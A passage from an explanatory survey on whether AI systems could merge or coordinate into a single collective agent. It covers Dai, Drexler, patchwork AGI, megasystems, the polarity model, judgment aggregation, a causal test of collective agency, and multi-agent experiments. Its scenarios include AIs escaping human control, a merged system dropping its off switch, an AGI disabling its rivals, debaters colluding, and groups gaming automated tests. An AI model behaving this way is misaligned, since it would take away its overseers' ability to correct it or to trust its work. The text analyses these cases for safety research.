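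Defenders of the argument think enforcement is a bigger obstacle to human cooperation than bargaining. In a large company, for example, everyone might be better off if people stopped shirking and playing politics, but nobody can enforce a promise to stop. If most failures to cooperate are like this, AI systems that solved enforcement would gain a great deal even if they bargained no better than people. Still, some disputes last even when it is easy to check whether people have done their part, as when couples quarrel for years over who does the dishes.

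### Checking the successor

Dai expected a new system's goal to be easier to verify than the program an existing system was running. That would be true if engineers wrote an AI system's goal in readable code, but they train today's models and can't reliably tell from a trained network what it will try to do. A and B would have to solve the alignment problem for their successor before they could safely give it everything they had. If they didn't share their makers' goals, because their makers had failed to solve that same problem, they might still solve it if they were much more capable than their makers, but they couldn't take that for granted.

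Each system would also have to check that the other handed over everything. A company can't easily hide a factory during a merger, but an AI system could hide a copy of itself on a distant computer with access to some money. The copy could then compete with the merged system for resources that the original had promised to hand over. People may be easier to hold to such an agreement than software, since each person has only one body and can't easily hide it from the police.

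### Law and human correction

The economist Robin Hanson had compared a future full of capable robots to a foreign country where someone plans to retire. Retirees need the locals to respect their property but not to share their values, and they are safest if the locals use the same law with one another. Dai's *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* argues that AI systems that could merge would not need law to keep the peace among themselves, so trying to keep them using human law would probably be futile.

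That conclusion is too strong if merging is difficult or happens late, because separate systems would need contracts and courts in the meantime. But people could lose the protection of the law even if the systems never merged. The European powers were rivals in the 1880s, but they agreed at a conference in Berlin on rules for claiming African territory, without any African representatives.

The other consequence is that an AI system people can correct seems unable to merge with one they can't. Suppose A's owner can switch it off or change its goals, and B has no such owner. If the merged system kept the off switch, B would be giving A's owner control over its future. If the merger removed the switch, A's owner would lose control, and a system that accepted correction wouldn't allow that without permission. Dai saw this as a problem for AI safety, because a system that couldn't join the others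 might be unable to compete with them.

AI systems are less likely to merge as long as most of them have owners. The money and computers that agents use today belong to companies and people. Two agents could not pool them unless their owners agreed, and the owners would often be competitors. A competition regulator could also object. The argument for merging therefore applies best to systems that have already escaped human control, so a merger by agreement is more likely to follow a loss of control than to cause it. A merger could still make the loss harder to reverse, because people could no longer play one system off against another.

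### Whether coordination would improve suddenly

Matthew Barnett accepts that AI systems will be able to coordinate, and that some will eventually be much better at it than people. He objects to treating this ability as nearly unlimited from the start. Today's systems can't merge, and he expects coordination to improve gradually. If so, people would see power becoming more concentrated among AI systems before the harm became extreme, and they could pull back.

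Barnett also expects AI systems to be only modestly better than people at coordinating when people hand over control of the world, if they ever do. If so, people would never face perfectly coordinated AI systems while still in charge. He adds that law and trade tend to emerge wherever agents differ in power and values, because even the powerful usually find that they lose less that way than by going to war.

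A gradual improvement can still end with a single agent, but that doesn't answer Barnett's claim that people would have time to act. The weaker part of his argument is the assumption that they would use that time. If systems that coordinate well make more money, pulling back means giving some of it up, and Kulveit and colleagues have argued that competition makes this hard for both companies and countries. Barnett's objection is stronger against a sudden merger than against one that takes place over decades.

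### Drexler's services

The argument from emergence starts with the way companies already build and use AI. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, a talk from January 2019, the engineer Eric Drexler reasoned that AI systems come out of research and development, which is a collection of tasks. AI can automate tasks, so it can eventually automate the development of AI. This would lead to "comprehensive AI services", a collection of systems that could do any task people wanted, including building new services. The collection would be general, although each service might be narrow.

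Suppose a hospital wanted a drug for a new infection. One AI service could search the literature, another could design molecules and another could plan the trials. If no service could predict side effects well enough, a development service would build one that could. Each would stop when it finished its job, and none would need a general goal of curing disease.

*Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler's full report, criticises the habit of picturing superintelligent AI as the mind of a rational agent. He points out that this picture began as an idealised model of human decision makers. The EA Forum's *Comprehensive AI Services* reports his view that agents are just one kind of product AI developers can offer and that progress doesn't depend on them. His work is therefore an argument against the idea that great capability requires a single agent, though other writers have since used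 it in arguments for group agents.

His view allows for agents as one product among many, so the large number that companies have built since 2019 is at most weak evidence against it. A customer who buys an agent to write software hasn't made it part of a larger mind. It would be stronger evidence against his view if services began to pursue shared goals without anyone having designed them to.

### Patchwork AGI

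*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) argues that general intelligence may first appear as a patchwork of limited agents. The case is partly economic. The best models are too expensive for most tasks, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. This creates demand for many specialised agents and for software that sends each task to the right one.

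The paper's example is a group of agents that writes a financial analysis report none of them could write alone. Agent A is in charge and asks agent B to find market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings, agent D runs code to analyse the trends, and A combines the results into the report.

Agents have to find and understand one another before they can work like this, so Tomašev and colleagues think shared communication standards may matter as much as the agents' own skills. Current standards include the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent. The network will stay sparse if connecting agents remains expensive, but it could grow faster than the safeguards around it if connecting them becomes almost free. A patchwork AGI might develop slowly as skills accumulate, or suddenly when someone introduces a better program for assigning tasks.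 It might not need an agent in charge, since agents could borrow or buy skills directly from each other.

Some of the members could be people. A network might hire a person to visit a building or to give an expert opinion on one narrow question. Tomašev and colleagues would still count such a network as patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the AI agents set the objectives and coordinated the work. If a person sets the objectives, the network is closer to an ordinary company that uses a lot of software.

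A patchwork AGI might arrive unnoticed, because there would be no single system to test. Tomašev and colleagues suggest asking whether a network routinely solves tasks that none of its members can solve alone, across enough different fields to count as general. Researchers could track the hardest tasks that the best groups of agents complete and how often new partnerships produce new abilities. They could also look for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information.

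These are sensible measures of capability, but not of unity. The agents in the example write a financial report because somebody asked for one, and they would write a holiday itinerary if a customer asked for that instead. A stable cluster would be better evidence than a single report, but two banks also exchange a lot of information every day without wanting the same things. Formal tests of unity require evidence about how a group chooses.

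Part of the economic case may also weaken. Tomašev and colleagues wrote that most models could complete only those software tasks that would take a person less than three hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives an estimate of at least 16 hours for one model, Claude Mythos Preview, as of May 2026. As single models improve, fewer tasks will need a patchwork. Specialised agents could still be cheaper, but combining them to save money doesn't provide general intelligence that a single model lacks.

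### From AGI to superintelligence

In another Google DeepMind report, *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues ask how AI might progress from human-level AGI to artificial superintelligence (ASI), which they describe as a system more capable than large organisations of people. They consider four routes: more computing power and data, new methods, AI that improves AI, and large groups of AGI agents working together.

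The group route depends on a very large number of agents. Genewein and colleagues estimate that "effective compute", which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient programs, has grown about tenfold a year. Another ten years at that rate would multiply it by 10 billion. Each AI system that can run today could then, in theory, run as more copies than there are people on Earth. They stress that the estimate is uncertain, and much of the computing power might go to larger models or to research.

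A group of AI agents would have some advantages over a group of people. Copies of one model should have fewer conflicts with one another. A person running a company with 100,000 employees can't talk to them all, so the company needs layers of managers. An AI chief executive might be able to. Agents could also coordinate through prices, as traders do, and solve problems that none of them understood.

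Genewein and colleagues also suggest that fully automated companies could become group agents, with beliefs and motives that their members don't have. They borrow this idea from philosophers who study human organisations. A human company has a board that settles disputes, accounts that record what it owns and a chief executive who can commit it to a contract. If an automated company had the same arrangements, it might be a group agent for the same reasons. But people would have designed it that way, so it would not show that a loose network of agents becomes a group agent by growing.

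They say their main uncertainty about the group route is that emergence in systems of many agents is "poorly understood". Human groups do better than individuals partly because people work in parallel and partly because they specialise. Einstein, for example, could not have worked out general relativity if he had spent his days farming. In AI groups today, much of the specialisation is superficial, since the specialists are often the same general model with different instructions, and the gains tend to come from working in parallel. Experiments have begun to test whether a group of near-identical agents can become more intelligent than its members, but the question is still open.

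Larger groups also spend more effort on coordination. Ten agents have 45 possible pairs, while 1,000 agents have 499,500. A central agent could reduce the number of conversations, but it would have to process 1,000 reports, and its mistakes would affect the whole group. Persuasive errors could also spread from agent to agent, and a few hostile agents could mislead the rest.

The report lists seven possible bottlenecks for AI progress in general: a shortage of good training data, the money and energy required, the limits of neural networks, research that gets harder, difficulty in forming new concepts, difficulty in evaluating superhuman work, and deliberate slowdown. Groups of agents might help with some of these. For example, Genewein and colleagues think a group could go far beyond human level even if learning mainly from human ideas kept each member near that level.

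They also explain why that might not work. A model trained only on texts from before Newton would probably not arrive at relativity, because it would lack ideas such as universal gravitation and the tools of calculus. A billion copies of the model would lack them too. Vinge made a similar point when he asked what a dog's mind could achieve if it ran faster.

The evaluation problem may be worse for groups. If an automated test scores their work, many agents searching at once are more likely than a single agent to find a flaw in the test that lets them score highly without doing what people wanted. The group's scores could then rise while its work became less useful.

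### Megasystems

In *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2024), the philosopher Susan Schneider applies similar reasoning to the whole internet. She and Kyle Kilian had earlier described "AI megasystems", networks that form when many AI services connect and interact. Some belong to one company, as with Alphabet's email, search, maps and document services, which share data and work together. Others would combine services from competing companies, with nobody in charge of the whole.

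Schneider and Kilian call the problem of controlling such a hybrid the "Megasystem Control Problem". Each company tests its own chatbot, but the systems may behave unexpectedly when thousands of them interact, and no company or government has authority over them all. Schneider compares the present approach to explaining how a flock moves by studying one bird. It may be hard to say which services belong to a megasystem, because one app can be part of several networks and some other parts of those networks may be secret.

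Schneider uses "emergence" to mean "weak emergence", in which the behaviour of the whole follows from its parts but would surprise someone who knew only the rules for the parts. Her examples include economies and ecosystems. Both can do great damage that nobody intended, so her warning about control is reasonable. But neither acts on one set of goals, so they are poor evidence that a megasystem would.

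She also cites an OpenAI experiment in which AI players in a game of hide-and-seek learned, without being taught, to gather objects to gain an advantage over the other team. This shows that interacting AI systems can develop new abilities, but the researchers had set the teams and the goal of winning, and the two teams stayed opponents.

Schneider's definition of a global brain covers both "autonomous" systems, which have goals of their own, and "leashed in" ones, which an organisation controls. She expects a global brain to exist within five to ten years if it doesn't already. A sufficiently capable and connected set of Google services could meet her definition while still doing what Google wanted. Its unity would come from Google's ownership. A hybrid megasystem has no owner, so it would need another source of unity, and she does not show that it would have one.

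### One dominant system or several

Even if AI systems never merged, one of them could defeat the rest. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call the question of how many would remain the "polarity problem". They assume that the first AGI to seek power will want to disable its rivals before they can stop it. Whether it succeeds depends on three lengths of time: how long it needs to prepare an attack, how long a rival needs to prepare a defence, and how far the rival lags behind. The first system wins if

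attack time < lag + defence time.

The attacker has an advantage because the rival has to make up its lag as well as build its defence. If the rival is 60 days behind and needs 3 days to build its defence, an attack that takes 6 days comes 57 days before the rival is ready. If the rival is 15 days behind and the attack takes 30 days, the rival is safe after 18 days, before the attack comes. When Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat these values as averages with some uncertainty around them, the chance of a single dominant system is nearly 100% in the first case and about 0.3% in the second.

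People who can't estimate exact times can use the model by judging whether the lag, the attack time or the defence time is longest. One system must win if either the lag or the defence time is longer than the attack time. In an example where the lag is probably months and the other two are days, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein put the chance of one system winning at 92% or more. This is a minimum because a lag and a defence time that are each shorter than the attack time can still together exceed it.

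These numbers illustrate the model and aren't forecasts. In computer security, attackers tend to do better when both sides invest little, because each may find a different flaw and the attacker needs only one that the defender missed. Defenders may do better when both invest heavily, since they can find and fix nearly all the flaws. The lag should shrink as more companies approach AGI at the same time. Narayanan and Kapoor noted that openly available models follow the best ones within months. A lag of months is short by most standards, but it would be far too long if an attack took only days.

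Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think several systems would probably be safer for people than one. If each new AGI had a 10% chance of sharing human values, a single dominant AGI would probably not share them, but about a tenth of a large population would. People might also gain some influence by joining coalitions, as small countries do. The main danger is that a long war among the systems would kill people as bystanders. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider their judgement tentative and would change it if such wars were likely enough.

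Several systems that survived might still merge later, on terms that depended partly on their relative power. In the worked example, if A had a 90% chance of winning a war, it would want at least 49 of the 100 units, while B would accept anything above 0.6. Suppose instead that ten equally powerful systems merged, with each system given equal weight and each valuing its share at the square root of the number of units. If they had ten different goals, each goal would get 10 units, so one system that shared human values would secure a tenth of the resources for those values. But if the other nine all had the same goal, that goal would get about 99 units and human values about 1. People would therefore have much more to fear from a merger if most of the other systems were copies of one model than if they had separate origins and wanted different things.

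## Formal tests of whether a group is a single agent

A group can't act as one agent if its views contradict one another, and they can do so even when each member's own views are consistent. The philosophers List and Pettit showed this in *Aggregating sets of judgments* (2002), using an example from legal scholarship. Three judges have to decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. Under the law, the defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract (P) and the defendant's conduct would break a contract of that kind (Q).

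| | P: valid contract | Q: conduct would break it | P and Q: liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge B | yes | no | no |
| Judge C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge's views are consistent. Judge B, for example, thinks there was a contract but that the defendant kept to it, and so finds no liability. But if the court decides every question by majority, it holds that there was a contract, that the defendant broke it, and that the defendant isn't liable. This happens because A and B think there was a contract, A and C think the defendant broke it, and only A accepts both claims.

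List and Pettit also give a starker example, in which three people who own the company they work for consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Two think the danger is serious, two think the device would work, and two think they could bear the loss of pay. Yet all three vote against buying it, because each rejects one of the three reasons.

A group can also contradict itself over several months. A political party might vote in January to cut taxes, in June to spend more on defence, and in September not to cut other spending. A majority could support each decision, but the party can't carry out all three without borrowing.

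Legal scholars had called this problem the "doctrinal paradox". According to List's *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason*, Pettit introduced the broader name "discursive dilemma".

### Why a better voting rule doesn't help

List and Pettit proved that the problem isn't peculiar to majority voting. They looked for a procedure that would always give a group a view on every question, with no contradictions, and with acceptance of whatever followed from its other views. No procedure can do this if it also meets three conditions:

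- It works for any combination of views that consistent members might hold.
- It counts every member equally.
- It treats all propositions alike, and decides each one only by what the members think of that proposition.

If the court required two thirds of the votes, it would still contradict itself. If it required unanimity, it would avoid the contradiction but have no view on any of the three questions, since the judges don't all agree on any of them.

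A group that wants to act as one agent therefore has to give something up. It could vote only on the premises and derive the conclusion from them, which means no longer treating all propositions alike. The court would then find the defendant liable. Or it could vote only on the conclusion and take no official view of the reasons, in which case the court would find the defendant not liable. In List's example, a university committee may grant a lecturer a permanent post only if she is excellent at both teaching and research. If the members' votes follow the same pattern as the judges', she gets the post under the first procedure but not under the second.

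Groups can also give one person, or a few, the power to settle contradictions. List and Pettit think company directors have this role, unless shareholders revolt. Or the members can talk until their views are similar enough for majority voting to give consistent results. Suppose they can stand in a line so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no. With an odd number of members, majority voting then gives the group the views of the person in the middle, so the group is consistent if that person is.

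Voting on the premises can give members a reason to manipulate the result. In the court's case, Judge B thinks the defendant isn't liable but can see that the court is about to find otherwise. If B dishonestly votes that there was no contract, the court finds by two votes to one that there was none, and the defendant goes free. Only Judge C really believes the court's official view that there was no contract. This would puzzle anyone who treated the court as an agent with its own beliefs, but Judge B's aim explains it.

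List and Pettit later used results like these to argue that group agents are real and can't be reduced to their members. Alexander and Morley (2021), in *Accounting for groups*, reply that the theorem's conditions neither describe how groups really form judgements nor set a standard that groups ought to meet. This criticism affects what the theorem proves about groups in general, but a group that does vote on each question separately would still contradict itself whenever its members' views followed the judges' pattern.

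Consistency isn't enough for agency either, since a committee could hold consistent views and never act on them. In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, List and Pettit also required a group agent to have states that work like beliefs and desires, and a way of processing both. They thought a group could meet these requirements even if its members didn't share the group's beliefs or desires.

### Predicting a group as one actor

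It is hard to look inside a network of AI agents for anything like beliefs and desires. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes a test that depends only on behaviour. By this test, a group is a collective agent if a simple model of one rational actor pursuing a goal correctly predicts what the group does.

The simple model also has to make correct predictions when somebody interferes. Ten commuters who leave the motorway at the same exit every morning look like a convoy, and a model in which one driver decides for everyone would fit both groups perfectly while the exit is open. If the police close the exit, a convoy will find another route together, but the commuters will probably scatter, which the model would fail to predict.

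The researchers model the group as a causal game, a diagram showing agents' decisions, chance events and each agent's utility, with arrows from causes to effects. In the version they use, every item also has a rule that determines it, and an agent's rule can depend on other rules in the diagram. An intervention fixes one or more of these rules. For example, a researcher might change how much utility an action gives and then work out how each agent would change its strategy.

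They mostly assume that agents choose a best response, meaning a strategy that no alternative would improve on, given what everybody else is doing. In symbols, if c stands for all the other rules, s is a best response when it gives the highest possible value of

E(U; s, c),

the average utility the agent can expect from using s in those circumstances. Something counts as an agent with utility function U if it chooses a best response in all possible circumstances, including those that never arise in practice.

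The other tool is causal abstraction, which specifies when a simple model is faithful to a detailed one. It needs two translations. One, written τ, turns detailed outcomes into simple ones, such as the votes of a million citizens into a national policy. The other, written ω, turns interventions on the members into interventions on the group. The simple model is an abstraction of the detailed one if, for every intervention y that the translation covers,

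P(τ(V); y) = P(V*; ω(y)),

where V stands for the outcomes in the detailed model and V* for those in the simple one. A researcher should get the same probabilities whether she intervenes on the members and then summarises the result, or summarises the intervention and applies it to the simple model. This has to hold for the empty intervention too, so the simple model must also be right when nobody interferes. If the simple model passes and its single decision-maker is an agent, the group is a collective agent.

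### Goals that fit any behaviour

A test like this would be useless if every object passed. Suppose someone claims that a stone is an agent whose utility is 5 whatever happens. Lying still is then a best response, but so is anything else the stone could do, because every outcome gives it the same utility. A constant utility function fits anything a stone, a person or a government does, so it doesn't predict what any of them will do.

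Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a non-trivial agent as one whose decision rule, not just its action, differs between at least two sets of circumstances. An ordinary thermostat turns the heating on when the room is cold. If somebody rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still turn it on when the room was cold, making the room colder. Its actions vary with the temperature, but its rule never changes, so it isn't a non-trivial agent. A person who wanted to be warm would soon change their rule and stop using the heater.

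This definition excludes stones and thermostats, but it still allows some empty descriptions. A device whose rule changed haphazardly whenever its surroundings did would count as a non-trivial agent with a constant utility function. So anyone who uses the test also has to check that the goal they attribute to the group rules out some behaviour.

### The actor and the critic

Many programs that learn by trial and error have two parts, an actor and a critic. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring and adjusts its predictions to make them more accurate. The actor takes the action with the highest predicted reward. Neither part maximises the true reward, since the actor responds only to predictions, and the critic would do just as well by accurately predicting a low reward as a high one.

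Yet the whole program behaves like a single agent seeking reward. Suppose the left lever on a machine gives a reward 35% of the time and the right lever 65%. An accurate critic predicts 0.35 and 0.65, so the actor pulls the right lever. If an engineer swaps the probabilities, the critic's predictions swap too, and the actor pulls the left lever. A model with a single reward-seeking agent predicts the same choices.

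Jørgensen and colleagues proved that the two models always agree in a version with one decision, however the actions affect the surroundings and the surroundings affect the reward. This solved a puzzle from earlier research, in which a standard method for reading incentives from causal diagrams had suggested that neither the actor nor the critic has any incentive to influence its surroundings, although the program as a whole seemed to have one. A safety inspector who checked the actor and the critic separately could miss that incentive too.

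The agreement depends on the critic being accurate. If an engineer made the critic overrate the left lever, the actor would pull that lever even when the right one gave more reward. The simple model couldn't represent this because it leaves the critic out. Programmers design actors and critics to work together towards one reward, so the example doesn't show that agents from different makers would develop a common goal.

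### Groups that can't be agents

The researchers also proved that a group can't be a non-trivial agent if three conditions hold. The first is that every member follows a rule that stays the same whatever happens to the rules elsewhere. The second is that the simple model keeps all the information the group's decision is based on. The third is that any change one could make in the simple model corresponds to some change in the detailed one. For example, the ordinary thermostats in an office block don't add up to a non-trivial agent, no matter how many there are or how complicated the building is.

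The condition about information is needed because a model that lumps different situations together can make a fixed rule seem to change. If a thermostat responds to temperature but the model records only "winter" or "summer", a milder winter will look like a change in the thermostat's behaviour.

AI agents are harder to classify than thermostats. A language model's weights usually stay fixed while it works on a task, but its behaviour changes with its instructions and what it reads. A researcher could describe this as one fixed rule applied to new information or as a series of different rules, and the proposition might apply under the first description but not the second.

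Jørgensen and colleagues hope that results of this kind could support debate, a safety method in which AI systems argue against each other to expose each other's mistakes. The method fails if the debaters secretly work together, so a proof that they can't form a collective agent would help. The proposition is only their first example of what such a theory might contain.

### Countries that vote on pollution

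The researchers also tried to measure how close a group comes to being one agent. They simulated 1,000 citizens in five countries, the smallest with 99 people and the largest with 412. Each country voted on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility was

aq − bq² − dQ²,

where q is the pollution from the citizen's own country, Q is the world total, and a, b and d vary from person to person. People therefore gain from some pollution at home but are harmed by the total. The researchers then reduced a by different amounts for different citizens, as taxes or campaigns might, and calculated how the countries would vote.

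The simple model had five agents instead of 1,000. It gave each country a utility function of the same form as a citizen's. The researchers trained a neural network on 1,000 sets of changes to translate the citizens' new preferences into one preference for each country, then tested it on 500 new sets. They compared its errors with those of a baseline that always predicted the pollution levels from before the changes.

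| Voting rule | Error of the baseline | Error of the simple model | Simple model compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 1.254 | 0.062 | 95% lower |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | 89% lower |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | 9% higher |

Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, citizens report their preferences, payments give them a reason to be honest, and the country picks the level that gives its citizens the highest total utility. That total has the same form as one citizen's utility, so the simple model can describe the country exactly. The remaining 5% of the error must therefore come from the neural network's imperfect learning, not from a lack of unity in the countries. The citizens' total utility is also the kind of combined goal that Dai proposed for AI systems that merge by agreement, with equal weights.

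Median voting, in which the country adopts the middle vote, did nearly as well, although no formula guarantees this. This result is more encouraging for the method because real committees can take a median vote, whereas the researchers call the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule unrealistic.

A group can score badly because it has no stable goal, even though its behaviour makes perfect sense on each occasion. Under random dictators, one randomly chosen citizen's preferences decided everything a country did in each round. The simple model failed because it couldn't predict who the next dictator would be. With a permanent dictator, the same country would fit the model exactly.

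These results come from a simulation that suits the method, because the citizens responded perfectly to one another and the researchers gave the countries a utility function of the right general shape. They describe the example as a proof of concept. They set no level of accuracy at which a group counts as an agent, and say the right measure of error depends on the situation.

### A firm, a market and a thousand copies

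A researcher could test whether a car maker is a single agent by asking what it would do if steel became more expensive. If its designers, buyers and factories all switched to aluminium wherever that raised profits, a model that treats the firm as one profit-seeking agent would predict its behaviour well. If each department protected its own budget instead, the model would predict badly. She could also intervene inside the firm, for example by paying sales staff by the number of cars they sold instead of the profit on them. The firm could still count as a single agent if its behaviour changed as though it now cared more about volume.

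Most firms would probably pass the test for large decisions, such as whether to build a factory, because a board settles those and its orders bind everyone else. They would do worse on the thousands of small decisions that no board sees, so the result depends on which part of a firm's behaviour is tested.

A market is harder to classify. Suppose four buyers would pay up to 10, 8, 6 and 4 for a bicycle, and four sellers have costs of 3, 5, 7 and 9. At a price between 6 and 7, two bicycles sell. A single actor maximizing the total gain from trade would also choose two sales, with gains of 7 and 3, because a third bicycle would cost 7 to supply and be worth only 6 to its buyer. If every seller's costs rise by 4, sales fall to one in both cases.

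An ideal market therefore passes the test on the number of sales, although nobody in it cares about the total gain. Jørgensen and colleagues mention markets among the groups that people might reasonably see as a collective despite their members' different aims. But if the sellers formed a cartel, a single actor that wanted the largest total gain would break it up. Nobody in the market has that goal, and the sellers profit from the cartel. A researcher who tested only changes in costs would therefore conclude that the market is an agent, but would not if they also tested cartels.

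Genewein and colleagues expect copies of one base model to have fewer conflicts with one another than people do, but copies with the same goal can still fail the test. Suppose a thousand copies have to choose a file format. Each gets 1 if they all use the old format, 2 if they all use the new one, and 0 if they mix the two. If all thousand currently use the old format, none can gain by switching alone, so keeping the old format is a best response for each. A single agent in control of all thousand would switch them all to the new format.

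Jørgensen and colleagues give a two-agent version of this example. Both outcomes are stable for the two agents, but only the better one is possible for a single agent, so the simple model isn't faithful. If the agents instead use "first mover rationality", in which each chooses assuming that the other will adapt, they both choose the better option and count as one agent. Whether two agents with identical goals form a group agent can therefore depend entirely on how they reason about each other.

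Copies of a model might find such reasoning easier than strangers do, because one copy could conclude that the others, being the same program, will choose whatever it chooses. Jørgensen and colleagues note that AI agents may deal with copies of themselves or read each other's internal parameters, which would make other kinds of rationality more relevant, but they leave this for later work.

Different instructions could also divide the copies. If 500 of them were buying for one company and 500 were selling for another, a change in the buyer's budget would directly change the goal of only the first 500. A model with two opposing agents would predict the negotiations much better than a model with one. The members of a patchwork AGI could be divided in the same way, since they might be excellent at finding and hiring one another but still work for different customers.

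The test can't be applied to real AI agents just by observing them, because it depends on how they would behave in other circumstances. It also assumes that each agent has settled on a strategy that suits the others' strategies. Agents that are still learning can instead cycle through strategies, each adapting to what the others did last. Jørgensen and colleagues discuss how to extend the test to learning agents and language models, but they haven't tried it on either.

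### Intending to act together

Many philosophers would say that this test misses what makes a group an agent. John Searle and Michael Bratman, for example, argue that people act together only if they share an intention or commitment to do so. Some accounts also require each member to keep in mind what the others are thinking. If shared intention is required, a market has no agency, however well a simple model predicts its sales, because buyers and sellers don't intend to do anything as a group. *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel, 2026) contrasts List and Pettit's theory with the psychologist Michael Tomasello's research, which uses experiments and evolution to explain how people came to coordinate their intentions.

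Jørgensen and colleagues accept that there may be more to agency than their definition captures. They set shared intentions aside because they want to know whether treating a group as one agent helps to predict it. They also think the philosophical accounts generally lack the mathematics to identify collective agents or predict when they will form. This is a reasonable choice for AI safety. If a network of AI systems kept restoring its own access to a bank's computers whenever someone cut it off, the bank would need to know what the network would do next, whether or not its members had formed a joint intention.

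The two approaches also overlap, because a shared intention often shows up in behaviour when somebody interferes with the group. For example, the drivers in a convoy regroup after a road closure because they intend to travel together. But a researcher has to think of an interference that would reveal the intention, and knowing what the members intend would help her choose one.

Neither consistent views nor good predictions show that a group is conscious. A company could pass every test here without there being anything it feels like to be that company. List (2021), writing on group agency and AI, treats consciousness as a separate question. He raises the possibility of conscious AI systems deserving a stronger moral status, but considers this very hypothetical for now.

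## Experiments on groups of AI agents

Most experiments on groups of AI agents so far have tested how capable the groups are, and fewer have tested how unified they are. How well a group does depends largely on how its members' mistakes combine.

### How mistakes combine

Suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question by majority vote. Each is right 70% of the time, and they make their mistakes independently. The vote is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

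0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784.

If three independent agents are each right 70% of the time, a majority vote raises their accuracy to 78.4%, and eleven such agents would reach about 92%. But if all the agents fail on the same questions, accuracy stays at 70% regardless of their number. Voting also lowers the accuracy of agents that are wrong more often than right. Three independent agents that are each right 40% of the time would be right only 35% of the time as a group.

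Mistakes build up when agents pass work along a chain. If each of 20 handovers is 98% reliable, the chain succeeds with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. If someone corrected half the mistakes at each handover, each would be 99% reliable and the chain would succeed about 82% of the time. Teams therefore tend to do better when members can work in parallel than when each step depends on the one before.

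### Teams compared with single agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers without checking them. A centralised team had a manager agent that divided up the work and checked the results. In a decentralised team, the agents debated, and a hybrid team combined a manager with some direct conversation between workers. The experiments used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

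| Type of task | Score of a single agent | Change with an independent team | Change with a centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| Searching the web | 31.8% | −35% | 0% |
| Running a computer by typed commands | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −15% | −3% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −11% | −1% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% |

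The changes are relative. In financial analysis, for example, the centralised teams' score rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. One agent could read the news while another read company filings and a third looked at a company's operations. The Minecraft tasks had little work to divide. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. In a team, one agent looked up the recipe, another checked an inventory that all of them could already see, and a third did the crafting.

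The average change across all types of task and team was −0.3%, but a different selection of tasks could easily have favoured teams. The figures for software and typed commands are less certain because each system attempted only 20 tasks of each type.

A fair comparison would give the single agent as much computing power as the whole team. Kim and colleagues say they did this by matching the number of steps and the amount of reasoning text, which averaged 4,800 tokens, or pieces of words, per trial. But they also report that teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent, which is hard to reconcile with that claim. If the teams did use more, the results where they did worse than a single agent are stronger evidence against teams, but part of their gain in financial analysis may have come from extra computing power instead of teamwork.

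Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Smit and colleagues compared debate among agents with the less compute-intensive method of asking one model the same question several times and taking its most common answer. Debate did not reliably do better.

Kim and colleagues found that extra agents brought little or no benefit once a single agent could do more than about 45% of the tasks. Of the patterns they found, this one held up best in their statistical checks. It makes sense, because a single agent that usually succeeds leaves a team less to improve, but the team still has to coordinate. If the threshold is general, teams will lose their advantage on each type of task as models improve, which would weaken the case for patchwork AGI. However, people also keep giving agents harder tasks, on which single agents may start below 45% again. The threshold also comes from only six sets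 of tasks and models that are more than a year old.

The teams were small, so these results are a poor guide to groups of thousands. In tests with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best in teams of seven, while debating teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer agents. The number of turns grew roughly as (n + 0.5)^1.72, where n is the number of agents. By this formula, ten agents would take about 157 turns to do work that takes one agent about seven.

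Managers reduced some errors. Single agents lost track of earlier information at a rate of 16–25%, compared with about 8% in centralised teams. Coordination failed most often in hybrid teams, at a rate of 12.4%, compared with 1.8% in centralised ones. Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, but this number is an estimate of the extra work that errors created, based on how much text the agents produced. By the more usual measure, the share of tasks that failed, teams made errors only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as common.

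A single agent might be able to replace some teams of specialists. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) reports that one agent with a library of skills can come close to a team's performance while using far fewer tokens. This fits Genewein and colleagues' observation that much of the specialisation in AI groups is superficial. The agent did worse as the library grew, especially if some skills were easy to confuse, but sorting the skills into a hierarchy helped.

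### Why teams fail

Cemri and colleagues studied how teams of AI agents fail. Their collection, which *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) summarises, has 1,642 records of teams working in seven software frameworks. They sorted the failures into 14 types and three broad groups: people had designed the system badly or given the agents unclear roles, the agents misunderstood one another or worked at cross purposes, or nobody checked the result properly.

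An AI model labelled the full collection, but people helped to create the categories. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) explains that Cemri and colleagues worked with expert annotators to develop the categories from 150 records. The annotators agreed closely, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

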